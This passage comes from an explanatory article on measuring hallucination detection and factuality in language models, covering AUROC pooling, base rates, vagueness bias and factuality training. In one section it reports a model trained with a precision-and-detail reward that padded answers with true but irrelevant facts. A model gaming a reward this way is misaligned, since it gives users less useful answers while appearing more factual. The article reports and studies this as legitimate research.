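| QuCo-RAG | Generated text only | 40,000 examples to train the fact extractor | About 4 trillion tokens, with a 28-terabyte index | About 100 hours on 128 processors to build the index; no GPU for searches |

Most of the work in SpanUQ is producing the labels, which its training time doesn't include. The labelling model had to compare each of about 293,000 claims with 20 answers, making almost six million judgements. Each new language model needs its own set of labels, while QuCo-RAG's index can serve any number of models. A public service already provides searches of the OLMo-2 corpus.

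The choice of signal may depend on access to the model. Companies that sell access to a model generally don't reveal its activations, so their customers can't run a probe on the model itself. QuCo-RAG still works without them. With OLMo-2's corpus as a substitute for the unknown training data, it raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy on the same multi-step questions from 50.1% to 59.7%.

A user could also feed the finished text to an open model and run an entity probe on that model. Among the five open models, this typically changed the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. The AUROC could drop more when the writing model is much more capable than the reading model, because the probe would then have to classify many true names that the reading model has never learned.

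## What does this mean for measuring factuality?

Suppose a text has 800 ordinary units, of which 5% are wrong, and 200 names, of which 30% are wrong. A detector gives every ordinary unit a score of 1 and every name a score of 2. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each group, because wrong and correct units in the same group get the same score, but its AUROC over all 1,000 units is 0.72.

The pooled figure compares each of the 100 wrong units with each of the 900 correct ones:

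| Wrong unit | Correct unit | Pairs | Does the wrong unit score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Name | 60 × 140 = 8,400 | tie |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 40 × 760 = 30,400 | tie |
| Name | Ordinary | 60 × 760 = 45,600 | always |
| Ordinary | Name | 40 × 140 = 5,600 | never |

The wrong unit scores higher in 65,000 of the 90,000 comparisons, counting ties as half. The detector separates names from ordinary words, and names are wrong more often, so its score is somewhat useful for deciding which parts of a text to check first. But it doesn't indicate which names are false.

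### Hard questions and wrong answers

Pooling answers to different questions has the same effect. Zhou and colleagues measured it with several certainty scores, including the *logit gap*, the difference between the log-probabilities of the most probable token and the twentieth most probable. For each score, they tested whether a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question, and whether questions the model usually gets right have a higher average score than those it usually gets wrong.

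On average across five models and three benchmarks, the logit gap correctly ordered answers to the same question 61.5% of the time and correctly ordered questions 74.0% of the time. Entropy did so 53.2% and 66.4% of the time. Chance is 50% in each case.

These are different kinds of comparison, so Zhou and colleagues also compared individual answers throughout. If $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of right-wrong pairs from the same question that the score orders correctly, and $A_{\text{diff}}$ is the share for pairs from different questions, then

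$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}} A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}} A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

where the $N$s are the numbers of pairs. For the logit gap, $A_{\text{same}}$ was 0.583 and $A_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.801. Since 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, which hides the weaker result almost completely.

Some of the advantage on questions comes from those that a model always or never answers correctly. Without them, the 74.0% fell to 66.6%, and its lead over the 61.5% was small enough to be due to chance, though the lead for entropy was still clear. The tasks were competition mathematics and science questions, so the gaps may be different sizes for names, but the same formula applies with entity types in place of questions.

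### Is there a type component in the entity benchmarks?

In HalluEntity, a rule that flags every noun, proper noun and number, whatever its probability, would probably catch about 60% of the wrong words and flag about 35% of the correct ones, judging by the error rates for each part of speech given earlier. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two rates, which is about 0.62 here. Surprisal reached 0.57, although that was measured on text units rather than words.

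This matters most for Focus, which has the best AUROC on the benchmark (0.78), because it scores only keywords and gives every other word a 0. Some of that AUROC must come from this filter. With the word-level rates above, even a perfect ranking of the keywords would bring the AUROC only to 0.73, so the filter evidently separates text units better than it separates words. Focus's AUROC among names alone is unknown.

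Yeh and colleagues plot false-positive and false-negative rates for each entity type, and adding the two rates is a quick way to check how well a detector separates wrong entities from correct ones within a type. For example, a detector with no information about which dates are wrong flags wrong and correct dates equally often, so its two rates add up to 100%. The further the sum falls below 100%, the better the detector distinguishes within that type, at least at the chosen threshold.

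Even when a study scores only entities, as *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* does, differences between citations, dates and people can raise its result if models get some of these wrong more often than others.

Group differences can also be mistaken for a hidden signal. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a consistency score on RAGTruth, the annotated model responses used in the study of first tokens. The AUROC was 0.524 for Llama models, 0.509 for GPT and Mistral models, and 0.556 for all models pooled. Reversing the sign of the score for GPT and Mistral raised the pooled AUROC to 0.669, and the paper concludes that pooling had hidden a useful signal.

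The family results suggest another explanation. A pooled AUROC is a weighted average over pairs of answers within families and pairs across them. Within families the AUROC was close to chance, so the 0.669 must come mainly from pairs across families. Reversing one family's scores can widen the gap between the two families' scores, and if one family hallucinates more, that alone raises the AUROC.

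*The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds, one harder to detect than the other, and shows that the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector can therefore appear to improve from one model to the next just because a smaller share of the second model's hallucinations are the harder kind.

Labelling mistakes can add a further bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves that random mistakes pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any method, whereas mistakes that correlate with the detector's scores can favour it. The paper's example is answer length, but the proof covers anything that affects both the labelling mistakes and the scores. Obscurity could be one such influence, since a correct name that is missing from reference works may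 be labelled incorrect and also get a high uncertainty score.

A simple test for a type component is to compare the detector with a baseline that scores each unit only by its type's error rate in separate data. A detector that barely beats this baseline adds little information beyond type. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies the same idea to another shortcut, comparing detectors with a text-only baseline and treating an AUROC difference of less than 0.05 as a sign that the benchmark may be rewarding surface features. The more direct test for a type component is to calculate AUROC separately for each type.

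### Precision falls as models improve

An AUROC within each type still doesn't tell a reader how far to trust a flag, because that depends on how many names are wrong. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

The probes with adapters had a recall of about 70% at a false-positive rate of 10%. If both stay fixed, 1,000 names give these results:

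| Names that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 105 | 85 | 55% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% | 0.7% |

The detector is equally good at ranking names in all three rows. At a 15% error rate, slightly more than half of its flags are right. At a 1% error rate, a reader would have to check about fifteen flagged names to find one error, and the detector would miss three of the ten errors.

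The calculation may overstate the detector's performance at low base rates. As models improve, their high-uncertainty errors probably disappear first, so the remaining errors may be harder to detect.

Real base rates vary even more. In *HalluScan* (2026), 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions were hallucinated, compared with 74% for open-domain questions and 93% for scientific ones. A detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 15% on the commonsense questions and 99% on the scientific ones. Flagging every scientific answer would already give a precision of 93%, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks. A published precision is therefore of little use without the base rate, and a developer who moves a detector to a new model needs to estimate both again.

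### Vague text can score better

Some systems use token probabilities to rank whole answers and keep the one with the lowest average surprisal. This can favour a sentence that avoids names. De Niro won an Oscar for *Raging Bull* but not for *Taxi Driver*. Suppose the five tokens of "He won an Oscar for" have a total surprisal of 3.0 nats, and treat each film title as one token. The probabilities are assumed:

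| Ending | True? | Token probabilities | Total surprisal (nats) | Mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Raging Bull* | yes | 0.20 | 4.61 | 0.77 |
| *Taxi Driver* | no | 0.20 | 4.61 | 0.77 |
| his acting | yes | 0.30, 0.90 | 4.31 | 0.62 |

The vague sentence ranks first by either measure. Choosing it avoids the false title but also discards a true and more informative sentence, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two films.

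Deleting high-scoring words has the same effect on a larger scale. In the example with 1,000 units, removing the 200 highest-scoring ones would lower the error rate from 10% to 5%, but it would also remove all 140 true names.

Vague text doesn't always have the advantage. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) compared correct but general endings with specific but wrong ones in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*. Their title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone unsure whether the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria could say only that he was born in Australia.

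The researchers used eight kinds of facts, such as birthplaces and company headquarters, and had another model write ten general endings for each fact. They also replaced the real subjects with invented ones, so that no specific answer could be correct. They measured average surprisal in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smaller models assigned lower surprisal to the general endings, and the larger models to the specific ones, even when those were wrong. The preference for specific endings also grew with more context in the prompt.

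Models don't always penalize specific text, and larger ones can favor it. Wording may explain part of this reversal. The general endings included phrases such as "a region in his country", which few writers would put after "was born in", and a large model may give them a low probability for that reason. The Pythia models are also base models, not trained to answer as assistants. A ranking by average surprisal therefore mixes truth with specificity and style, and one can't assume which texts the bias will favor.

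### Measuring how much a text contains

Checking claims against sources doesn't rely on token probabilities, but it can also reward vagueness. The usual measure is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that the sources support. A biography that makes only one claim has a precision of 100% if the sources support that claim.

One remedy is to set a number $K$ of supported facts that a user would want. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach, since nobody can list every fact that a good long answer might include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) has an easier case, because the input lists the claims that the text should contain, and $K$ is simply the length of that list. If $S$ claims are supported and $N$ are not,

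$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{S + N}, \qquad \text{recall@}K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

and F1@$K$ is their harmonic mean. With $K = 20$, a biography with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1@20 is 0.40. One with 25 claims, of which 20 are supported, scores 0.89 despite its five errors.

The result depends heavily on $K$. If $K$ were 5, the short biography would have a perfect score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) consider the choice of $K$ semi-arbitrary and prefer to report the number of supported claims directly. But the number of claims doesn't measure how informative they are. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) acknowledges this and also reports annotators' ratings of the level of detail in a sample of biographies.

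Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight the facts instead. They retrieve documents about the topic, extract a list of facts, and have a language model rate each fact's relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. If $w_k$ is the combined rating of fact $k$, then

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the text includes the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving out the film that made an actor famous then costs more than leaving out a minor television role.

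On biographies, six models had precision between 6% and 14% and unweighted recall between 3% and 11%. The retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted most claims, so the low precision reflects limits in retrieval as well as model errors. True but obscure names are penalized here, as they are under a token-based score. Weighting facts by importance could also disadvantage these names if the ratings favour well-known facts.

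### Must higher precision cost detail?

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to trade detail for accuracy on request. They had Mistral-7B write biographies, then split the biographies into facts and asked the model whether each fact was true. They used the probability of the answer "True" as the model's confidence. They then deleted the least confident facts until the required share of the remaining facts was correct, and trained the model on the shortened biographies.

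When users asked for a biography with no errors, 23.6% of the trained model's outputs met the target, compared with none of the original model's. When they asked for 90% correct, an easier target, only 12.6% met it. The stricter request probably produced shorter texts, which are easier to keep free of errors. Removing every doubtful fact from the original model's biographies would have left almost nothing.

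Chen and colleagues found the same drawback with one training method but not with others. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and checked claims with VeriScore, a program that searches the web for evidence. They trained one version on the most precise of ten answers to each question, and others with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward for good ones. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often another model rated the new answer above the original.

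| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Learning from the most precise answers cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. The reward for precision did not, perhaps because its formula favours longer answers, although it was meant to reward precision alone. The formula divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so an answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.50, and an answer with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

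Rewarding precision and detail gave the best scores on both but made the answers less useful, because the model added true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said little about him but listed many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for relevance largely prevented this. On biographies, training for precision and relevance raised precision from 26% to 47% and the number of supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8.

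This is good evidence that precision and detail can rise together, although it rests on automatic checks with no human validation. It also shows that a count of true claims can be inflated. Evaluating biographies would require checking whether they include the names and dates a reader wants.

### How do readers respond to highlighted words?

False alarms matter less if readers treat a highlight as a reason to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and four of the eight answers were correct. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

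A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded red according to their token probabilities. The content of the answers was the same for everyone.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
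| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase was similar whether the AI was right or wrong. It had no significant effect on how often they followed links or searched. Some participants said the shading helped them see what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise". The diagram of steps didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

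Readers may have agreed more because they took unshaded words as confirmed. If so, a detector that shades true names and leaves confident errors unmarked could make readers doubt correct names and more readily believe the errors. The study didn't test this, because it didn't record whether people checked the shaded words in particular. The effect on agreement was also modest, and the researchers tested many outcomes. The three displays also calculated uncertainty differently, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone. Still, they give reason to doubt that highlighting uncertain words will by itself make readers more careful.

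### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is to publish results by entity type, including the number of wrong and correct items and the false-positive rate for each. Tagging software can sort the names by type, but the groups become small. For a type with 20 wrong and 180 correct names, a detector with no skill would have an AUROC of 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.13. Names from the same biography aren't independent, so the true margin is wider.

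Measuring AUROC within a type stops the difference between names and prepositions from affecting the score, but a single type can still mix different kinds of facts. In a biography, for example, a detector could score well on the "person" type just by separating the subject's name, which is nearly always right, from the names the model has to supply. Counting only names the question doesn't contain would help. Dates have a similar problem, since a person has one date of birth but many dates on which something happened. Comparing facts of the same kind, such as birthplaces with birthplaces, is the cleanest test but needs the most labelled data.

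A developer can also set a separate threshold for each type, so that the detector flags, say, 10% of correct names and 10% of correct ordinary units. This reduces false alarms on names, but it ignores a real difference in error rates between the types. In the example with 1,000 units, the score can't separate correct units from errors within either type, so these thresholds would flag a random tenth of each. Of those 100 flags, 10 would be on errors. Flagging all the names would give 200 flags, 60 of them on errors.

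Even a good detector has this problem. If it caught 70% of the errors in each type at a false-positive rate of 10%, 75% of its flags on names would be right but only 27% of those on ordinary units, and the same highlight would mean two different things. A better approach is to turn each score into an estimated probability of error, using both the score and the error rate for the type, and then apply one threshold to that probability. For a flag, the calculation is

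$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

which gives odds of 3 to 1 for the names. The estimates need labelled examples of every type, and they go out of date when the model or the kind of text changes. They would also keep true names under more suspicion than other words as long as names really are wrong more often.

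Checking claims against sources is the only one of these remedies that can show a particular name is correct, but it is also the most expensive. Chen and colleagues report that VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds using 32 high-end graphics processors, and cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human checking. Using a token-based score to choose which claims to check first could reduce the cost, much as some systems use uncertainty to decide when to retrieve documents. A false alarm would then lead only to an extra search, which the reader would never see.

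Sources have gaps, so a factuality check should distinguish contradicted claims from those that merely lack evidence. Jafari and colleagues count the two separately, and contradicted claims were the smaller group for every model and dataset. A claim about someone's birthplace is probably false if a reference work gives a different one, but it remains open if the work doesn't mention the birthplace. For an obscure person, "open" may be the most accurate label available.
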